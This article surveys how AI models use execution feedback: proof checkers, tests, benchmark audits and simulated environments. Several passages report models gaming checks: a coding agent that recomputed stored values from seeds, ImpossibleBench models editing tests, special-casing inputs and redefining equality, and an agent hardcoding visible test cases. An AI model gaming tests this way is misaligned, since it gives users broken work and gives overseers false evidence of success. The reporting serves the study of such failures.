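The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the first, they instructed the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. In the second, they trained it on pairs of solutions to prefer one that reasons from the output over one that relies on the output alone.

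| GPT-4.1 with interpreter | Accuracy | Miss rate | Wins against unmodified version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The judge preferred both modified versions, and training reduced the number of missing steps. But the step score fell for both, and training raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000. The instruction lowered accuracy by about two points, so it may be a poor choice for someone who only wants the answer.

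### When a search is enough

A correct answer may not need a derivation. For example, a numerical search can give the user the right minimum without one.

This objection holds for some problems, because their answers can be checked directly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 and presented in July 2026. The conjecture was that every polynomial map in a certain class can be reversed by another polynomial map. Regardless of how the model found the counterexample, anyone can confirm by calculation that it belongs to this class and sends two different inputs to the same output.

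Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, which no single object can settle. They also describe a benchmark, HorizonMath, that accepts a formula if it matches a very precise numerical value. In HorizonMath, such formulas count as conjectures until someone proves them.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had an answer key for the competition problems, so they could tell which searches had succeeded. A user doesn't have one, and GPT-4.1 with the interpreter got 73% of these problems wrong. For that user, the derivation is useful as a reason to believe the answer. A search can provide an equally good reason if it covers every case or produces something that can be checked, but a search over a sample of values does neither.

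### Proof checkers

Proof checkers provide execution feedback that isn't limited to the cases someone has tried. The most widely used one in this research is Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. It would accept a proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every *n*, but reject any attempt to prove that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, however many values the model had tested.

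A model can use Lean in the same kind of loop as Python. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which the model edits a proof file, and Lean returns errors and a list of what remains to be proved. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks that it proves the original statement without adding any assumptions. The longest successful attempts took more than a thousand rounds. With GPT-5.5, the system proved 670 of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it settled eight of 236 problems listed as open.

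*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of formal problem statements, gives some idea of how much the feedback helps. On 100 statements with known solutions or simple proofs, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single response and 68.0% when it could use Lean over many turns. Some of that gain must come from the extra attempts.

Lean can expose mistakes that human readers miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and another AI system, Aristotle, translated into Lean. The mathematicians later noticed that a step in the draft was wrong, which puzzled them because the formal proof was already complete. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

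### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can miss the same kind of error as Python, because it receives the formal statement but not the intended one. It would accept a proof that the last loan payment is about 43 at an effective yearly rate of 8.4%, because that statement is true. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the statement as written.

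Small changes to a formal statement can alter its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary points.) If the formal version omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, it is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. If it puts "for every other point" before "there is a point", it means only that each value is matched or exceeded somewhere, which is trivially true because each value matches itself.

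The first mistake wastes effort, since no proof exists. The second is more dangerous because a proof exists and is very easy.

Lean's conventions can also make a formal statement differ from the intended one. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. In one example from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), the original theorem is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the formal version but doesn't contain the identity.

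That study measured how often such errors occur. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements into Lean, and 198 of its translations compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two language models graded whether each translation preserved the meaning, and human reviewers examined all 67 that the graders rejected. The reviewers confirmed 54 as errors, or 27% of the translations that compiled. The true figure is probably slightly higher, since in a sample of translations that the graders had passed, about 4% were also wrong.

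Feedback from Lean produced many of these errors. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and the graders accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the graders accepted 127. Accepted translations nearly tripled, but translations that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76.

A model that receives an error message can get the statement to compile by changing its meaning. This happened in *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs. One kind of student mistake was multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean can't compile such a step, so the system corrected the mistake while translating the step, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

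Newer models make fewer errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same 227 statements without tools, and over 94% of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only grader, rejected 54 translations across both models, but a closer review found only four real translation errors among these. The review relied partly on Claude Opus 5.5 itself and did not cover the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training, but the improvement still looks large.

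Research mathematics is harder to translate, and people make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand and reviewing them. AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

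*OEIS Open* (2026), however, reports that a human reviewer found no mistranslations among the 44 conjectures about integer sequences that an earlier AI system had settled.

| Statements examined | Number | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements translated by the GPT-5.2 agent that compiled | 198 | 54 (27%) |
| Annals of Mathematics, after human review | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| Sample from Formal Conjectures | 100 | 14 (14%) |
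| Settled conjectures about integer sequences | 44 | 0 |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the statements differ in difficulty and in how much review they had already received. Zero out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Browning and colleagues' experience suggests a human reviewer can miss things.

Most unfaithful statements also don't lead to false success. Of the 14 in the *Formal Conjectures* sample, only three were weaker than intended and could have given a system credit for solving an easier problem. Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove.

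Trying to disprove statements is a good way to find ones that are impossible to prove. Moalla and colleagues' system exposed several errors in Formal Conjectures this way, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition. This method can't expose a statement that is true but too weak. For those, it helps to test the definitions on simple cases and have an expert compare the statement with the original.

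Settling the statement before anyone looks for a proof also helps. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker that accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to a trusted copy, so a model can't make its task easier by changing the wording. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the original problems, compared each of their 18 newly formalized conjectures with its source.

*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory, found three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by its own AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and restructured its proofs more and more drastically. A person eventually showed that they were false by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rereading a statement after repeated failures to prove it, a step that Lean's error messages would not have prompted.

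## What passing tests leaves unknown

A proof checker needs a formal statement and a proof, and most programs have neither. Developers usually run a program on chosen inputs instead and compare its outputs with answers they already know. Suppose someone turns the earlier loan program into a function that returns the number of payments and the size of the last one. Two tests for it might be:

```python
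assert loan(12000, 0.084, 350) == (40, 120.09)
assert loan(12000, 0, 350) == (35, 100)
```

Each line contains an input and an expected output. Python raises an error if the function returns anything else, so the model receives a pass or fail result. The program with the wrong interest rate passes the second test but fails the first because it makes the last payment 42.92.

The two tests cover only two loans, so passing them doesn't show what the program does with a loan of 13,000. The tests are also reliable only if the person who wrote the expected outputs got them right. Someone who had misread the rate would have put 42.92 in the first test, which would then reject the correct program.

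### Three hundred passes

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of real inputs, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs independently and at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%, because a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That may not be good enough for a bank, since a 1% failure rate means 10,000 errors in a million loans. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million passes.

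Passing tests limits the likely failure rate only if the tests resemble real use. A loan program based on the algebraic formula would divide by zero and crash on an interest-free loan. If 5% of real loans are interest-free and the tests include none, the program can pass all 300 tests and still fail on 5% of real loans.

Passing 300 random tests normally gives 95% confidence that a program fails on at most 1% of real inputs, but not if someone used those tests to choose the program. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs that each fail on 2% of real inputs, independently of one another. Each has only a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. A tester who knows about all 1,000 programs can correct for this by dividing the 5% allowed error by 1,000, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 3.2%.

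Even this correction fails when the model reads the test results and rewrites its program, as it does in the feedback loop. In the extreme case, it could write this:

```python
def loan(amount, rate, payment):
    return (35, 100) if rate == 0 else (40, 120.09)
```

This function passes both tests but is wrong for almost every other loan. Tests that had no influence on the program would make the original limit valid again.

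### The requirement gap and the model gap

More tests can't fix every kind of mistake. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish two gaps that lie outside the testing process. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want from a program and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the developers assumed and the conditions the program meets in use. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.)

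The paper also defines an evaluation gap, in which a program passes the tests but breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions, often because the tests cover too few cases.

In the earlier examples, the phrase "8.4% a year, charged monthly" leaves a requirement gap because it allows two readings. The rusty bridge illustrates a model gap, and the formula that gives 40 primes in a row before failing illustrates an evaluation gap. A proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two. Random tests drawn from real use also narrow the model gap, at least for the inputs, but they don't help if the expected outputs are based on the wrong requirement.

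Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can write a rule against it, and what they want and the conditions of use both change. The only exceptions are narrow ones, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A tester can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but this doesn't establish how fast the circuit runs or how much power it uses.

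### A key-value store that recomputed its data

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write such stores from scratch and revise them repeatedly to make them faster.

After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became roughly six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the speedup, found a random-number generator in the code that handled reads. The benchmark generated each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed procedure, so the agent wrote a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The recomputed values matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed.

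The group's main experiments used 250 million keys and 100-byte values. At that size, the trick would shrink the stored values from 25 GB to 4 GB, small enough for fast memory. But it would be useless for customer addresses, which no store can recompute from a seed.

Krentsel and colleagues count this case under both gaps, because the requirements didn't mention keeping arbitrary values and the benchmark's values were predictable. The first reason is debatable, because in the example specification that Liu and colleagues print, a read returns the last value written. A store can do that for arbitrary values only if it keeps them in some form, so the requirement may have been adequate and the test data inadequate. Unpredictable test values alone would have exposed this store.

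Liu and colleagues also use an auditor, a language model that periodically inspects the code for shortcuts and writes tests to block them. In a run on recorded traffic from Meta, the agent used each key directly as a position in an array, which works only if the keys are densely packed whole numbers. The auditor's test scrambled the keys in a way the agent couldn't see, and the store failed. The replacement store handled 17% fewer operations per second.

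Another bug in the same run returned corrupted data about once in 225 million reads. Three hundred random reads would have had about a 1 in 750,000 chance of exposing it. The automated checks found it because they made up to 1.07 billion observations during the run.

The finished stores still had faults that the benchmark couldn't detect, because it measured each one for only 30 seconds. None of them reclaimed the space used by old data, and several would eventually have reached a fixed limit and shut down.

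### Generating more inputs

Automatically generated inputs can expose errors in programs that pass a small set of tests. An early example is EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues released in 2023 to add tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It uses a language model to suggest inputs, alters them automatically to make many more, and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution. With about 80 times as many tests, the largest drops in pass@k scores ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on *k*.

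Later audits examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a change to the project's code, called a patch, and the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on patches from three coding agents. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark, 7.8% failed.

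They then had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix would behave differently. It managed to write such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Extrapolating from this sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

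One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating the point (1, 2) caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers repaired the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check in that mode. Both versions accept (1, 2), but the agent's version also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate.

### When the visible tests are only examples

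If the tests stay hidden until the program is finished, the model can't tune the program to them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden cases for 25 tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent builds the other agent from scratch, given a written requirement (for example, for an agent that translates scientific PDFs) and two cases on which it can test its work. The researchers then run the finished program on six hidden cases.

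On these hidden cases, a program that crashes or produces nothing usable gets zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the rest out of 100 against a list of points from the requirement.

Five models each attempted the ten tasks, making 50 runs. In 11 runs, the program finished development scoring at least 90 on the visible cases, but these programs averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The hidden-case average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so a high visible score did not indicate a better program. In one of the 11 runs, the agent had written the two visible cases directly into its code.

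The drop has causes other than tuning to the visible cases. By design, the hidden cases cover parts of the requirement that the visible ones omit, and the agent may never have built those parts. About 58% of the hidden runs with execution records ended in a crash, a timeout or some other failure to produce a valid result.

In five other tasks, the coding agent improved an existing agent. These tasks measure tuning more cleanly because the visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. On average, the versions the coding agent selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones.

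Wang and colleagues also varied the number of visible cases on two tasks, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows the average hidden score over three runs.

| Visible cases | PDF translation | Making slides from documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

Two examples helped a lot compared with none, but doubling the number brought no further gain. With so few runs, the fall to 15.2 could be partly chance. Telling the agent to write more cases and test its own program barely changed the slides score. The PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but that was within the normal variation between runs.

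### Programs that exploit their tests

A model that can see its tests may pass them without doing the task. Optimisation encourages this even if nobody intends it. When a system repeatedly revises a program and keeps the highest-scoring versions, it selects for shortcuts that the tests fail to detect as much as for real improvements. Reinforcement learning on test results rewards the same shortcuts during training.

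In ordinary tasks, it can be hard to tell whether a model solved the problem or took a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, therefore created tasks that no program could pass while following the written description. They did this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the descriptions. For instance, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. In the main experiments, they told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

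GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks that had been altered so that one expected output in each was wrong. It passed only 2.9% of similarly altered short exercises from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that returned a special answer for the tested input. In a few cases, the program counted the test's calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

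Zhong and colleagues also measured how changes to the set-up affected cheating. The figures below are for tasks with two contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to hand the task to a person (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
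| Several submissions with feedback (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The last row shows a drawback of the feedback loop. Allowing several submissions also raised the models' average score on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so the same feedback increased both honest and dishonest success. Letting models hand over the task helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models.

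Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on ordinary tasks. The reduction is little evidence of the models' honesty, because a model can hardly satisfy a false expectation it has never seen. Making the tests visible but read-only preserved scores on ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but other ways of cheating still worked.

These rates come from 2025 models on tasks that could not be solved honestly, so they do not show how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually possible. A model might also have taken the test as the more exact statement of what the user wanted, although its instructions ruled out that reading.

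### Checking the final state

A test that examines only an agent's messages and tool calls can miss errors in the result. An agent that handles refunds or bookings can make a valid call, politely confirm the change, and still have updated the wrong customer's record.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built mostly at Microsoft, of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, car insurance and staff support. In each task, an agent talks with a simulated user. Software then compares the database with the required final state and looks for unwanted changes. The agent can take any route to that state.

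Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of individual attempts, the highest rate of any model. Its pass^20 was 47.5%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as the leading models' failures were on Humanity's First Exam. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

According to the paper's abstract, many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the database. But wrong updates were the main sign in only 10.3% of failures, averaged over the models. Tool use was the main problem in 79.9%, for example when an agent couldn't recover from an error or a failed search.

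The rate of wrong updates also varied widely between models. They made up 27.8% of o3-pro's failures (about 22% of its attempts), but only 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures (about 0.7% of its attempts). Li and colleagues gave each failure only one label, so some failures in other categories may also have involved wrong updates.

Checking the database doesn't cover everything that matters to a customer. Only 30 of the tasks also check what the agent wrote in its final message. On the others, an agent could probably process the right refund, tell the customer the wrong amount, and still pass.

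### What human reviewers find

People can judge qualities that the tests don't check, as the reviewer of the key-value store did. To measure how much this matters, the nonprofit evaluator METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified problems. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

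The reviewers were strict, or at least inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. ("PR" is short for "pull request", a proposed change.) Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' passing patches would have been rejected. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, or 35 points without the adjustment.

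Reviewers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so fewer than half of the patches may have been wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, which human contributors normally get. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

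People can also examine the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task description never mentions, while others are too weak and accept incomplete solutions. For 9.4% of the tasks, experienced engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

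The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model must have filled in a detail that the task left out, either by guessing or from earlier exposure to the project's public history.

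## How simulated environments produce feedback

A model can rerun a loan program any number of times, but every attempt to book a flight with a real airline could cost money or take a seat that someone else needs. Developers therefore often connect the model to a simulator, which receives each action and returns a response.

People can write the simulator as a program, or they can have a language model make up the responses.

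| Simulator | What goes in | What it stores | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Objects, their properties and the forces on them | Positions and velocities | New positions and velocities at each time step |
| Mock service | A tool call | Records in a small database | A result or an error message |
| Copied website | Clicks and typed text | Pages and the data behind them | The next page |
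| Language model | A tool description, the history and a tool call | Text, such as the conversation so far | An invented response |

### Physics engines

*Mind's Eye* (2022) was an early attempt to feed a physics engine's results into a language model's reasoning. One of its example questions is which of two baseballs falls faster from the same height if one is heavier. A language model on its own chose the heavier ball. In Mind's Eye, a second model turned the question into code for a scene, and the physics engine MuJoCo simulated the scene. The software added the result to the question before the language model answered.

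*Mind's Eye* reports that simulated feedback raised accuracy on 39 kinds of physics question by an average of 27.9 percentage points when the model saw no worked examples, and by 46.0 points when it saw a few. It also reports that small models with this feedback did about as well as models 100 times their size.

The baseballs also show what a simulator can leave out. They land together in a vacuum, but in air a ball of the same size and twice the weight would land roughly 0.03 seconds earlier after a 20-metre fall. MuJoCo can model air resistance, but it simulates a vacuum by default, so someone has to add the air. The language model's answer was arguably right about real baseballs, although it didn't mention air.

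In Mind's Eye, the software set up the experiment. *PhysMent*, a benchmark from September 2026, has the model set up its own experiments in MuJoCo to find the information it needs. None of the seven frontier models tested got more than 67% right across 105 scenes. Allowing more rounds did not reliably help, and some models got worse. Even an accurate simulator is of limited use if the model runs the wrong experiment or loses track of the results.

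The form of the results can also affect how well a language model reasons from them. With MuJoCo's default time step, a five-second scene produces 2,500 sets of positions and velocities. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that language models reason better from events, such as a ball hitting a wall, than from these raw numbers.

Models can also write the simulation themselves, which brings back the problem of wrong programs that run without an error. *PhysCodeBench* (2026) includes a system for correcting such simulations, but its error corrector starts only when the code fails to run. The benchmark's scoring checks more than whether the code runs, for instance whether quantities that should be conserved stay constant.

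*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) trained models only on questions generated from simulated scenes, and the models improved on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The paper describes this as transfer from simulation to reality. But exam problems are idealised in much the same way as the simulator, so the result provides little evidence about how the models would reason about real objects. The paper also warns that simulators may encode assumptions that don't hold in the real world.

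### A mock airline

A mock service imitates a live one, usually with a small database and some code for each tool. A very simple airline might look like this:

```python
flights = {"XY12": {"price": 420, "seats": 2}}

def book(code):
    flight = flights[code]
    if flight["seats"] == 0:
        return "Error: sold out"
    flight["seats"] -= 1
    return f"Booked {code} for ${flight['price']}"
```

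If the agent books flight XY12, the function returns `Booked XY12 for $420` and one seat remains. The program updates its state correctly, so a third booking would fail. But it leaves out much that can happen with a real airline.

| With a real airline | In this mock service |
|---|---|
| The price rises to $465 while the customer decides | The price is always $420 |
| Other travellers buy the remaining seats | Seats disappear only when the agent books |
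| The agent's account may search but not book | Every booking call has permission |
| The airline takes a minute to reply | The reply is immediate |
| The payment goes through but the ticketing system fails | A booking either works completely or changes nothing |

A developer can add any of these, but has to know how the real service behaves. Suppose one call in twenty should time out. If the timeout comes before the line that subtracts a seat, the agent can safely retry, but if it comes after, the airline has already recorded the booking and a retry buys a second ticket. An agent that always retries would do well in a simulator where every timeout comes before that line.

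*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) trains agents partly on mock services, some run by fixed rules and others by language models. It builds in errors such as invalid inputs and missing resources, so that the agents learn to recover from them.

A copied website adds web pages to a mock service. For example, developers run their own version of an online shop so that an agent can place orders without paying and the developers can reset the shop after each run. The copy has no other shoppers unless someone adds them.

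*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists six projects that generate web environments for training agents. According to the paper, environments written as code behave predictably and make success easy to verify, but they cover only what a programmer can specify. Nobody can code a mock search engine that reproduces the whole live web, which is one reason to use a language model instead of code.

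### Inventing a response

Suppose a tool's description says that it takes two cities and a date and returns a list of flights with times and prices. When the agent calls it for London to Oslo on 14 March, a language model reads the description, the conversation so far and the call, then makes up a list in the right format, perhaps with a flight at 9:40 for $389. If the agent then books that flight, the model has to find the price in the earlier text and repeat it.

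Zuo and colleagues write this as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ)

Here *f* is the language model, *c* the description of the environment, *o* the responses so far and *a* the agent's actions, including the latest one. The hat on *ô* marks a prediction. Predicting the execution of code is a special case, because a program and its input usually contain everything needed to work out the output, whereas the description of a flight search doesn't contain the flights.

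*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2024) describes ToolEmu, a system that looks for dangerous mistakes by agents, such as paying rent into the wrong account. A language model invents the tools' responses, so the tools don't have to be built. ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time according to an automatic evaluator. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be valid in the real world. That is good enough for finding failures that a person will check, since a false alarm takes little time to dismiss, but it makes the failure rate itself less reliable.

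Text games offered a stricter test, because the game's own code determines the right answer. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 predict how actions change a game's state, and concluded that GPT-4 was still unreliable. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports GPT-4's accuracy on this test as 73.9% when the state should stay the same, 51.6% when it should change and 64.8% overall. If errors were independent, a simulator with 64.8% accuracy per step would get ten steps in a row right about 1% of the time.

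Having the model write the simulator as code avoids some of this drift, but the code can still misrepresent the world. In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a game about burying treasure in which the player had to put the soil back in the hole before putting in the box. Even after GPT-4 had revised its games, only 51% of three-step sequences in them modelled the physical world accurately.

### Gecko: rehearsing before the real call

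*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent can rehearse a task before using the real tools. In one example, the user wants a folder called `temp` inside another called `document`, but on its first attempt the agent creates `temp` beside `document`.

Gecko first uses fixed rules to check each call, such as that the tool exists and that numeric arguments are numbers. A language model then checks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool requires the stock symbol AAPL. If the call passes, a language model generates a simulated response and updates a written summary of the state. For a shopping task, the summary might change from three apples in the basket to two.

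When the agent finishes, a language model acting as judge compares the summary with a checklist drawn from the user's request. In the folder example, the judge flags that `temp` is in the wrong place and sends the agent feedback on what remains to be done. The agent tries again from a saved copy of the original state, so the misplaced folder is gone. Once an attempt passes, the software adds the plan from that attempt to the user's message, and the agent carries out the task with the real tools.

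Gecko's instructions make the simulated environment unusually permissive. If the agent requests a record that isn't in the summary, the language model must invent a realistic one rather than report that none exists. It must also let changes succeed unless they contradict something it has already returned. An agent that looks up a booking under the wrong name would therefore probably get an invented one.

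Zhang and colleagues had no correct responses to compare the invented ones with, so they measured fidelity indirectly. They had the judge assess each of GPT-4o's solutions to a set of multi-step tasks twice, once with real tool responses and once with simulated ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions with real responses and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The judge was therefore somewhat less accurate with simulated responses, but these results don't show how many of the invented details were true.

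Rehearsal improved every model tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a large set of tool-use tasks. GPT-4o went from 76.9% to 84.6%, and GPT-5.5 from 75.6% to 81.1%. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-4o gained 6.5 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2.4.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain all of the gain from rehearsal. On the multi-step BFCL tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.0% alone, 66.0% with a majority vote over five attempts, and 72.0% after rehearsal, which used less text than the vote. The gain also depended on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that passed any attempt containing a tool call, the score fell to 61.5%, almost the same as without rehearsal.

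### Real reads and simulated writes

Gecko can't access the database that holds an airline's bookings and available flights, so Zhang and colleagues used a mixed mode for τ²-bench. Tools that only read information query the actual database, while Gecko simulates any tool that would change it. During rehearsal, the agent works with the actual bookings but can't cancel one by mistake.

They compared this with simulating everything, using GPT-5-mini:

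| Rehearsal | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| All tools simulated | 75.2% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| Real reads, simulated writes | 78.5% | 65.0% | 71.8% |

With everything simulated, the average gain was only about a third as large. On the airline tasks, the gain was five more successes in 200 runs, which could easily be due to chance.

In the mixed mode, the real database doesn't contain simulated changes. If the agent cancels a booking in rehearsal and then looks it up, the database still lists it as active unless the software combines the real record with the simulated change. The "real" database in this experiment is τ²-bench's mock one, where prices don't change and nobody else is booking, so the experiment measures how well Gecko imitates another simulator.

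### Qwen-AgentWorld: training a model to be the environment

Gecko uses ordinary language models with careful instructions. In work published in June 2026, Zuo and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team instead trained models specifically to predict what environments return. They used more than 10 million interaction records from seven settings: tool calls, web search, the command line, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models receive phone and computer screens as text descriptions.

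Qwen-AgentWorld has no separate database, so the model has to work out the current state from its prompt. The prompt can give a starting state, such as the operating system, installed software and free disk space, and the software appends each action and response. In one case, the contents of a file had appeared several turns earlier, and the model correctly predicted the file's size, 53 bytes, by counting the characters. Zuo and colleagues describe state as the bottleneck, because fidelity falls when the starting description isn't detailed enough.

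Zuo and colleagues compared simulators' predictions with real outputs, which the Gecko study did not do. They recorded what real environments returned to strong agents on nine benchmarks and selected 2,170 responses for the simulators to predict. GPT-5.2 graded each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The table gives average grades on a scale from 0 to 100, not percentages of correct responses.

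| Setting | Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 68.2 | 70.1 | 54.9 |
| Software projects | 68.5 | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| Command line | 57.7 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Web search | 37.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| All seven settings | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 |

Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest overall score of any model tested, by less than half a point. It had been trained partly for this kind of test, with rewards for high grades on the same five qualities. Factual accuracy was the weakest quality, and web search was the hardest setting for every model.

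The grading is lenient about information hidden from the simulator. The output of a calculation must match exactly, but a software version or a file that existed before the agent started only has to be plausible. This is reasonable, because the simulator has no access to such details, but a simulator can get a good grade even when it gets them wrong.

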